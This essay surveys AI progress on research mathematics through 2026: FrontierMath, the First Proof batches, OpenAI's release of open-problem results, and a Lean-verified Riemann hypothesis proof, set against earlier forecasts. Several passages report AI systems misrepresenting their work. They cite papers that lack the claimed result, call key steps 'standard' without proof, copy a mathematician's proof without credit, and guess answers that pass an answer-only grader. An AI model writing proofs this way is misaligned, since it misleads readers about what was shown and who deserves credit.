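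How much the 33-fold ratio weakens the forecasts depends on whether it stays the same. If the task lengths on clean tests and in real work both double every 3.6 months, the gap is a delay of five doublings, or 18 months, and someone who otherwise accepted the AI 2027 forecasts would only have to move the dates back by that much. If real work improves more slowly, the delay keeps growing and the test results become less and less useful for predicting when a superhuman coder will arrive.

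Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal task length rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. That is a short period at one company, and employees may give a better model harder and messier jobs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers some support for Naam's view. It found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, and warned that progress on other work might not have sped up as much.

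The case that the gap is closing rests on trends in work that people judge or do themselves. The Remote Labor Index score rose about sixteenfold in just over a year, and METR's estimates for developers went from a slowdown to a probable speed-up. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the gains have reached AI research, where much of the work can't be checked against known answers. The developer trials and the Anthropic estimate are imprecise, but all three results would have to be wrong in the same direction for there to have been no real improvement.

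Both views can be partly right. The maintainers' reviews showed that automatic tests have overstated how much finished work a model can deliver at any given time, but the quality of that work has still improved quickly. People who agree about future test scores can therefore disagree by years about when a superhuman coder will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company whose staff expect human-level AI later.

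A direct way to test the disagreement is to give models real office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, but none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

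## Research-style test problems, FrontierMath and First Proof

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 to test much more advanced mathematics than olympiad problems, which need only school mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes 338 original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range roughly from undergraduate to research level, and the 43 in Tier 4 are harder still. Epoch AI has published twelve problems and keeps the rest private so that models can't learn the answers from the internet.

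On FrontierMath, a model can run Python while it works, and it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit. Nobody grades the reasoning, so the format is closer to that of MATH than to that of the olympiad.

One sample problem from 2024 is to find a polynomial *p* of degree 19 for which the curve *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) splits into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. For most polynomials of that degree, the curve has only two pieces, the line *x* = *y* and one complicated remainder. The polynomial must also have real coefficients and only odd powers of *x*, with coefficient 1 for *x*¹⁹ and −19 for *x*. The answer to submit is *p*(19).

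An expert might think of the Chebyshev polynomials, which turn the cosine of an angle into the cosine of a multiple of that angle. A scaled version satisfies *p*(2 cos θ) = 2 cos 19θ. Its curve consists of the line *x* = *y* and nine ellipses, and its coefficients meet the other conditions. The value of *p*(19) is the twentieth number in a list that begins 2, 19, 359, 6,802, 128,879. After the first two, each number is 19 times the previous one minus the one before that. The answer is 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

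A full solution would also prove that no other polynomial works, which requires a theorem about groups of permutations. The grading program checks only the final number, so a model that tried a well-known family of polynomials and found that it fitted would get full credit. Epoch AI acknowledges that models can "cheese" some FrontierMath problems this way, guessing the answer from an informal argument, though in research such a guess would be only a conjecture until proved.

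### The forecast for the end of 2025

The best FrontierMath score was 2% when the AI Digest survey opened and 24% after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. Respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

Much of that accuracy was luck. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. The combined median fell between the two, within a point of the result.

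The later respondents seem to have read too much into o3's jump. They also started from too high a figure, the 24% from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI's tests settled the forecast, and o3's highest score on those was 18.7%. The score rose by 22 points from that lower figure, while a forecast of about 50% implied a rise of 26 points from 24%. The starting figure therefore explains roughly half of the later group's error.

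Respondents judged their uncertainty fairly well. They gave 132 valid ranges, each meant to have an 80% chance of containing the result, and 76.5% of them contained it.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher FrontierMath scores than those who expected them later. Across the survey's five benchmarks related to AI research, the group expecting them later forecast slightly better. Their mean forecasting score was 0.059, compared with −0.014 for the other group, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Chance could easily produce a gap that small.

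Epoch AI's reviewer had made a worse forecast. In May 2025 he expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by year's end and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that mastered both would score around 75%. He later concluded that the levels didn't neatly separate the problems models could solve from those they couldn't.

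### Faulty problems and the scores of 2026

Errors in the first version of FrontierMath, which the forecast concerned, may also help explain the low score. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five.

Some of those problems could still be solved despite the errors, so the errors don't set a firm upper limit on the original scores. But a model gets no credit for a correct solution if the stored answer is wrong. The median forecast of 40% still accurately predicted the published score, but it is less clear that it accurately predicted what the models could do. People who forecast 60% or 75% may have been closer to the models' actual ability than the result suggests.

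Scores then rose quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4, or all but about one of the problems. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), reported on 12 September that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem still unsolved by AI. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Less than nine months earlier, the best system had failed more than half of the problems in the easier tiers, by Epoch AI's marking at the time.

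OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems and their solutions, so keeping the problems private gives less protection against contamination for OpenAI's models than for others. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but independent tests are useful for comparison.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Zibrowius, 2026) reports a test of 100 research-level questions with known answers, written by 49 mathematicians. Five models tried each question once and left 41 unsolved. Three of them then made 20 attempts each, which left 16 unsolved. Two models that reason for longer made three attempts each, which left two. A question counted as solved if any model answered it correctly even once, so these counts overstate how reliable a single model was. They still suggest that high scores on this kind of question didn't depend on access to FrontierMath.

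### First Proof's first ten questions

Proofs are harder to grade than numerical answers, and mathematicians had few unpublished proofs to use in a test. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians, including Martin Hairer, Daniel Spielman and Lauren Williams, released ten questions from their own research, which they had already answered but never discussed in public. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the questions as lemmas, or smaller steps, from larger projects. Each had a proof of about five pages or less. The group posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions.

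Anyone could take part, and the organisers did not grade the attempts. The AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. Some of the submitted proofs were nearly impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much people had helped.

OpenAI tried all ten questions with a model that was still in training. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, asked for clearer explanations after experts had commented, and picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI initially thought its proof for question 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Six days after posting the proofs, it thought at least five had a high chance of being correct.

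A wrong proof, unlike a wrong number, can convince the people who publish it. OpenAI employs professional mathematicians and still misjudged its answer to question 2, so a company's own count of its correct proofs is weak evidence until outside specialists have checked them.

### Blind refereeing in June 2026

For the second batch, the organisers set up a foundation and ran the systems themselves. Each system had 24 hours to work on ten new problems without human help. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues recruited 30 specialists to review the proofs without knowing which system had written them (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The specialists could call a mathematical gap minor only if they would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to fix it without a second review.

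The four systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a proof. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this figure combines the results of all four systems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best single system at six or seven.

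In one problem, a list of weights adds up to 1, and each weight counts with probability *p*, independently of the others, so the expected total is also *p*. The task is to find every value of *p* for which the chance that the total reaches *p* is at least *p*, whatever the weights. Suppose there are three equal weights and *p* is 0.34. Each weight is about 0.333, so at least two must count for the total to reach 0.34. The chance of that is about 27%, less than the required 34%, so 0.34 fails.

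Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, had proved that every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ works. Their main idea was to connect the problem to a conjecture from the 1980s about sums of numbers. ProofCouncil, a harness built by a team mainly from ETH Zurich, did not make that connection. It proved that 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on all work, and that every other value between 1/3 and 1 fails. It also proved that 2/7, 2/9 and similar fractions work, which appeared to be a new result. All three referees asked for only minor revisions.

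A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, based its proof of the same problem on a claim that supposedly followed from published work, but the referees constructed a counterexample to it. A test like FrontierMath could not have included this problem, because nobody knows the complete answer and a correct response can be partial.

Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to write out routine steps in detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. In some proofs, the systems called a key claim "standard" without justifying it, or cited a paper that did not contain it.

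Unpublished solutions can still resemble published ones. Richard Schwartz spent about four years, on and off, proving a conjecture about how short a Möbius band made of paper can be. His First Proof problem was a variant that the published theorem did not directly cover. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. ProofCouncil's version copied even his labels for points and lines but never cited him, which the organisers said would count as plagiarism in a human submission. Adapting a proof to a new setting is real mathematical work, but it is much easier than finding the original.

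Another problem, about a randomly driven equation, is better evidence of originality. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to solve it, and one system found a correct proof by a different approach that impressed the referees. But no system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that Larry Guth had solved in about two weeks, working on it a third of the time. The time people need to solve a problem is therefore an unreliable guide to how hard it is for a machine.

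### Nine out of ten in October

The third batch allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and penalised wrong answers. Referees scored proofs from −1 to 1, and a proof counted as correct at 0.5 or above. The table uses the results in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) and the list of models in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

| System | Main model | Problems solved, out of 10 |
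|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Siege declined to submit proofs for five problems and was right on three of the five it attempted. Every Humanize proof contained major errors. MerLean used the same model as Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone, so adding a harness does not always help.

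First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more problems than in June, at a lower cost. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, and Astra's cost $36, less than $4 per problem. The referees judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited other work adequately.

Ten problems are too few to measure small improvements. A system that could solve half of all such problems would solve seven or more out of ten about one time in six. The two batches also had different problems and scoring rules. ProofCouncil's nine is stronger evidence, since a system with a 50% success rate would solve nine or more only about one time in 93.

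How the organisers chose the problems could bias the scores in either direction. Before the second batch, the contributors tried their problems on several ordinary public models, which solved none of the ten in the final set. That made the set harder for AI than a random selection of lemmas. The page limits excluded results that need long proofs, which probably made the set easier.

First Proof tests Steinhardt's forecast more directly than any contest does, because systems must prove precise statements from current research. But it has no human score for comparison, because the contributors solved their own problems with no deadline and nobody measured how many of the ten an average mathematician could solve in a day. In February, OpenAI guessed that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the first ten in a week.

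### Problems that nobody has solved

Mathematicians had already solved nearly every problem in FrontierMath and First Proof, although they had only a partial answer to the one about weights. A researcher usually doesn't know whether a solution is within reach, and may spend months on a statement that is false or that existing methods cannot settle. First Proof keeps a little of this uncertainty by asking some questions without revealing the answer. On one problem in the second batch, a Princeton harness tried to prove that a structure did not exist when it did. The contributor of another problem and his collaborators had spent two or three hours trying to prove a statement before they found a counterexample.

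Research also involves more than proving statements. Abouzaid and colleagues give the example of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman could prove only after William Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new way of deforming them. The organisers said in June that they had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce such ideas.

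With unsolved problems, AI systems at least have no assurance that a solution exists. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. The systems had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

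| Test | What the system submits | Known solution? | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | A final answer | Yes | 98% |
| First Proof, third batch | A written proof | Yes | 70% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | A proof or disproof in Lean | No | 3% |

The fall from 70% to 3% does not measure how much easier a problem becomes once someone has solved it, because Bloom picked hard problems that other mathematicians had failed to solve, while First Proof's contributors picked results they had proved. Writing a proof in Lean also adds difficulty. A shortage of computing power is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since Astra's budget for each Erdős problem was about 80 times what it spent on each First Proof problem.

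The 3% is not an estimate for open problems in general, many of which have had little attention. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) is better suited to such an estimate because it tests models on conjectures randomly sampled from mathematicians' papers.

AI systems had solved several well-known open problems by the time Adamczewski and Bloom ran their test. They argue that one cannot work out a success rate from companies' announcements of such results, because companies seldom disclose how many other problems their systems tried. Outsiders often don't know how much the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped, either.

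## Open problems and the forecast of AI better than most mathematicians

Steinhardt framed his forecast about mathematicians as a testable comparison. The mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego, and the 2030 model would try to prove the same five theorems, chosen at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. He gave a 50% chance that the model would prove more of the five than the median professor and be faster than the median on the ones it proved.

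The test is easier than it may sound, because most professors in a large department don't work on combinatorics, which deals with arrangements of objects such as networks and grids. An expert on differential equations would have to learn some background before starting, while a language model has already been trained on text about every field. However, a tie counts against the model, and ties are quite possible with only five theorems.

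Nobody has tested whether AI is better than most mathematicians. The best evidence comes from open problems, because AI systems began solving them in large numbers in 2026.

### Forecasts by Szegedy and Cotra

The AI researcher Christian Szegedy made a bolder forecast in 2020. Computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, so he expected them to surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. Yang-Hui He, a mathematician who has applied machine learning to geometry since 2017, recounts this forecast in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) and recalls that his colleagues took it for a joke because the trend had only two data points.

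Doubts about the 2030 forecast were reasonable, because the famous chess match took place in 1997 and the Go match in 2016, and the same gap again would give 2035. Szegedy's comparison was also stricter than Steinhardt's, because at chess and Go the machines beat the world's best players. Yang-Hui He, however, now thinks 2030 was too cautious.

In January 2026, Cotra made two forecasts about mathematics for the end of that year. She gave about an 80% chance that AI could solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad, which it did in July. She gave about a 20% chance that AI could write a paper "from scratch" that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish.

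In August, on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she first decided that AI had also passed the harder test, after it settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked arguments. Several readers objected that AI agents still could not explain their research well enough to write the paper. She then called the result ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

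Her 20% forecast scores 2.3 bits of surprise if the paper counts, and 0.3 bits if it doesn't and nothing changes before the year ends. The words "from scratch" make a strict success even harder, because people chose the questions behind nearly all of the year's famous results.

### Why contest skill might not have carried over

After the gold medals of 2025, mathematicians had good reasons to doubt that AI would soon succeed at research. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Epoch AI that an olympiad gold was a good baseline for the hardest problems AI could solve, and he thought its abilities could stay "jagged", or uneven, for a long time. The Algorithmic Bridge ranked AI at the end of 2025 above students and below professors, able to win olympiad gold and solve the occasional lesser-known open problem.

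One reason for doubt was that research proofs are longer than contest proofs. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, a 30-step contest proof would be correct about 74% of the time, but a 1,000-step research proof would be correct only about once in 23,000 attempts. Another reason was that a model could become excellent at contest problems by learning a limited stock of tricks.

Lean rejects a faulty step and reports where the fault is, so a model can repair the step and continue. The argument about length does not account for such corrections. Developers also use Lean in training, rewarding a model whenever a proof passes. Yang-Hui He counts this among the main causes of the rapid improvement in 2026, along with letting models think for longer and having several agents check each other's work.

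AI quickly learned to write such proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a grant of several years to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. In September 2026, Claude finished a version in eleven days, in about 14 million lines. People had proved the theorem long before, so this took stamina and accuracy more than new ideas, but the argument about length was that AI would lack stamina and accuracy.

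Open problems provided a different kind of evidence against the criticism that models could only apply a set of known tricks.

### Results from May to September 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while the corners of a diamond made of two equilateral triangles with unit sides give five.

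For large numbers of points, Erdős used a square grid. In a grid with a spacing of 1, a point far from the edge has 12 others at a distance of 5, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes those distances 1. Choosing a distance whose square is a sum of two squares in more ways gives each point more neighbors at that distance, but the number of these neighbors grows very slowly as the grid gets bigger. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

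GPT-5.4 showed that some arrangements do. It used methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in this kind of geometry had not usually applied. The mathematician Will Sawin has since found a better proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites the result as a significant autonomous contribution by AI.

In July, Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture was that any rule made of polynomials can be undone by polynomials if it changes areas or volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere. (The exact statement uses complex numbers.) For example, the rule that sends a point (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) bends the plane but leaves areas unchanged, and sending (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes it. Claude's counterexample works in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case was still open when Yang-Hui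 He wrote about it in the autumn.

Two AI results in August were unrelated to the kind of problem Erdős posed. An internal Claude model found that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which means roughly that complex numbers can serve as coordinates on it in a consistent way. That question had been open for about 80 years, and the paper is about 120 pages long. An internal OpenAI model constructed the first known group that is not "sofic", which means roughly that finite groups of permutations cannot approximate it. Mathematicians had searched for such a group for about 30 years.

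The group was one of ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August from an early version of Astra. Finding all ten solutions would have cost customers about $2,000 in computation, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then wrote the manuscripts with the same model's help.

OpenAI did not say how many problems Astra had tried. Astra had failed on some, including Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1–5%, in which case Astra had tried at least 200 problems to get ten solutions.

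By the autumn, AI had helped to solve 10 of the 49 open problems in Epoch AI's collection. Mathematicians had graded the problems by importance before anybody solved them.

| Grade | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

AI solved five of the ten problems alone, and people working with AI solved the other five. Epoch AI credits AI with a solution only if the AI clearly supplied the core ideas, and Epoch AI usually relies on the human authors' reports to decide this. One author said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions, so Epoch AI did not count that problem as solved by AI.

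### OpenAI's release of 6 October

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers about 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release within days. OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them and fully solved about 6%.

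People chose the 4,000 problems, but did little else for most of them before the model answered. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about three hours of the computation available to ChatGPT Pro customers, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

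OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check the other prompts for hints. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said that an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had advised it on how to publish the results.

About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three papers almost at once and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The remaining papers need people to check them, and some depend on others. For example, a 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote.

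Specialists' reactions are some of the best evidence that the problems were hard. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens said he had thought one of the results, about the Riemann zeta function, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. The model had used the trick, and two papers that grew out of it, in "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems.

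Sauer's comment also shows how much the model relied on human work. It had learned the trick from mathematicians' papers and found another use for it. Mathematicians also reuse each other's ideas, but few know enough fields to do so as widely.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles such as setting many clocks to satisfy rules that each give the difference between two of them, for example that one clock is three hours ahead of another. If all the rules are compatible, the puzzle is easy, because setting one clock determines the others.

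A few wrong rules make the puzzle much harder, because following a wrong rule spreads the error to every clock set after it. Khot conjectured that when the clocks have enough hours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold at once from one in which only 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The conjecture matters because it implies that many practical problems are also hard. One is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method is guaranteed to get within about 12% of the best division. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

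OpenAI's model proved the conjecture, and the proof has a Lean certificate. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for most of her career. She found that the model had invented "a completely new bizarre code", built recursively and unlike the codes people had tried. The release also proved the main consequences without using the conjecture.

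Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without AI. Many of its citations were irrelevant, and it invoked earlier work without explaining why known obstacles did not apply. She asked Astra what one central component did, and it combined statements from throughout the paper to answer. The next day, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the release's proofs had yet been understood by anyone, even those a computer had verified.

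In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation quickly if it could consult a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. Most people who had thought about the question expected the answer to be no, but the release included the model's proof that it was yes.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann made his conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859. A simple formula estimates how many primes are below a number *x*, and the size of its error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The function's nontrivial zeros all have a horizontal coordinate between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that this coordinate is always 1/2.

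Before October 2026, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at each edge that narrows with height. One of the papers in OpenAI's release proved that there are no zeros beyond 7/8 or, by symmetry, before 1/8. OpenAI noted that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it may have taken far more than three hours of computation. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

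The improvement is large but leaves much to prove. About 1.8 × 10²² primes lie below *x* = 10²⁴. Ignoring slower-growing factors, a limit of 7/8 allows an error of about 10²¹ in that count, or around 5%, while the full hypothesis allows only about 10¹².

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. He had worked with internal Claude models. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that he posted a four-page announcement and that the proof itself was a Lean archive of 17 million lines. Reading the archive at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

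Confidence in the proof therefore rests on checking by computer. Lean could accept an archive that proves the wrong thing, for example if the author had redefined a term or added the conclusion as an assumption. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks that exclude this:

1. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics.
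2. Dozens of people compiled the archive without errors and got the same raw proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) confirmed that the proof assumes no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. All 175,187 of its modules compiled. The two communities certified the proof as correct a day after its release.

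Alpöge contributed more to the proof than people did to most of OpenAI's October results. By his own account, which Mowshowitz quotes, he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. By Epoch AI's standard, the problem would count as solved by AI only if Claude had clearly supplied the core ideas. The proof is strong evidence of what a good mathematician and a model can do together, since generations of good mathematicians had failed without a model.

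### Counting the famous problems

A count over a fixed list of problems is useful because a few spectacular results could give a misleading picture of the year. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked how many had been resolved by AI or by people who relied heavily on it. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

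An older estimate of the normal rate is similar. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning half were still open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about 21 problems out of 100 in 34 years, and in six months they would resolve a single problem from one in three such lists of 100. The pace in 2026 was around 90 times as fast. AI Impacts warned that biases probably distort the half-life, but no plausible correction would remove a gap that large.

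The count also tests a popular explanation for AI's success, which is that AI is mainly good at searching. Some of the first famous results, including those on unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture, were counterexamples. A machine can search for a counterexample by trying many candidates, whereas a proof usually has to cover infinitely many cases. If the explanation were right, AI's successes would be concentrated among false conjectures.

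Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had found over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in OpenAI's release, where 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples.

A problem's fame is only a rough guide to its difficulty, and companies have a reason to aim their models at famous problems. The count of famous problems solved by AI therefore overstates how much faster mathematics as a whole is advancing. It is more useful as evidence against the view that AI can solve only obscure problems that few people had tried.

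### Why 9% is not a mark out of 100

OpenAI's 9% success rate on open problems can't be compared with a professional mathematician's success rate on the theorems in a journal, because somebody has already proved every one of those theorems. A mathematician can presumably follow and often prove much more than 9% of them, but that doesn't show that the model is far below a mathematician.

A low score on open problems is compatible with almost any score on published theorems, because most open problems are ones that mathematicians have already tried and failed to solve. Suppose combinatorics specialists at several universities try to prove 100 conjectures in a year, and they prove and publish ten. A machine with exactly the same abilities would score 10% on the full list and 100% on the published theorems. On the remaining 90 conjectures, both the machine and the specialists would score zero.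 Mathematicians also don't know in advance which open conjectures are true.

A better human comparison for the 9% is the rate at which mathematicians solve open problems. If open problems have a half-life of 100 years, the whole profession would solve about 28 of 4,000 notable ones in a year. OpenAI's model fully solved about 234, by the company's classification. Many of the 4,000 were probably less notable than the conjectures AI Impacts studied, and people might have solved those sooner. But the median professor, working alone, would probably not solve any of the 4,000 in a year.

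The rate also depends on who picks the problems. GPT-6 Astra solved only 3% of the Erdős problems that Bloom selected for their difficulty, while Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement.

### Steinhardt's forecast in parts

The closest evidence on the share of theorems solved is Astra's result in First Proof, where it proved seven of ten recent research lemmas without help. If it had the same 70% chance with each of the five journal theorems, its chance of solving more than the median professor would be 97% if that professor solved one, but only 53% if the professor solved three.

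Three seems too high for people outside their own field, since even specialists needed weeks for some of the First Proof lemmas. A current model would therefore probably pass this part of the test, if the theorems were too new to be in its training data. Full journal theorems may be harder than lemmas, but Astra could score somewhat below 70% and still beat a median of one.

The speed condition is easier to meet. Steinhardt applied it only to theorems that the model solves, and a model that needs hours for a research problem will nearly always beat a professor who needs days or weeks.

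His broader claim, that the model would be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems, seems to have come true about four years early. The evidence is indirect but comes from much harder problems than the forecast required. Szegedy's claim is less certain because it requires a machine to be better than the best people. No mathematician has ever solved as many famous problems in a year as OpenAI's model did in one release, but an expert guided the most famous proof.

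Steinhardt also expected the model to produce at least ten times as much every few days as mathematicians produce in a year. If each of the 3,000 mathematicians he counted in the United States proved one publishable result a year, ten times their output would be 30,000 results. At OpenAI's success rate, a model would have to attempt about 320,000 problems. At three hours per problem, 13,000 copies could finish in about three days for roughly $30 million to $300 million.

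A large AI company could pay for that much computing power, but nobody has 320,000 open problems worth solving or could read that many answers. Steinhardt was largely right that a machine can check finished proofs, although more than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof. But automatic checking does not help with choosing what to prove.

### Questions, theories and explanations

Tao (2026) compares the shortage of good problems to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. Anyone can generate unlimited open questions, such as the value of a very distant digit of pi. Almost all are worthless, because the answer would reveal nothing else, or because they are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from the attempt. Tao worries that AI is using up good problems faster than mathematicians can replace them.

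Steinhardt's main forecast was about "well-posed theorems", so it left out the choice of which questions to study. His further claim, that the model could automate almost all mathematics research, has to include that choice, and the evidence that AI can make it is much weaker. Yang-Hui He and his colleagues have proposed the Birch Test as a standard for conjectures made by AI. The AI must produce the conjecture without human steering, people must be able to understand it as a precise statement, and it must be interesting and hard enough for mathematicians to work on.

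By the autumn of 2026, no major conjecture from an AI had passed, though two came close. Google DeepMind, working with mathematicians, found relations between properties of knots, but the mathematicians proved the relations themselves, so the conjecture was not hard enough. Yang-Hui He helped to discover an unexpected wave pattern in data about elliptic curves. Number theorists are still working on it, but people had guided the search.

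Proving and inventing overlap. Moshkovitz's "alien" code is a new mathematical object, and others may build on it. But the model invented it to settle a question Khot had asked, and did not explain why the construction works or what else it might be useful for. Bessis, a mathematician, opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems alone. By that measure, a correct but unreadable proof is unfinished.

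Mathematicians were already dividing their work along these lines in the summer of 2026. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Alonso Castillo-Ramirez described asking ChatGPT for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, with special properties. ChatGPT constructed one that he thought would have been very difficult to find even with a computer program. He had decided which properties mattered, and the example became part of a larger project of his.
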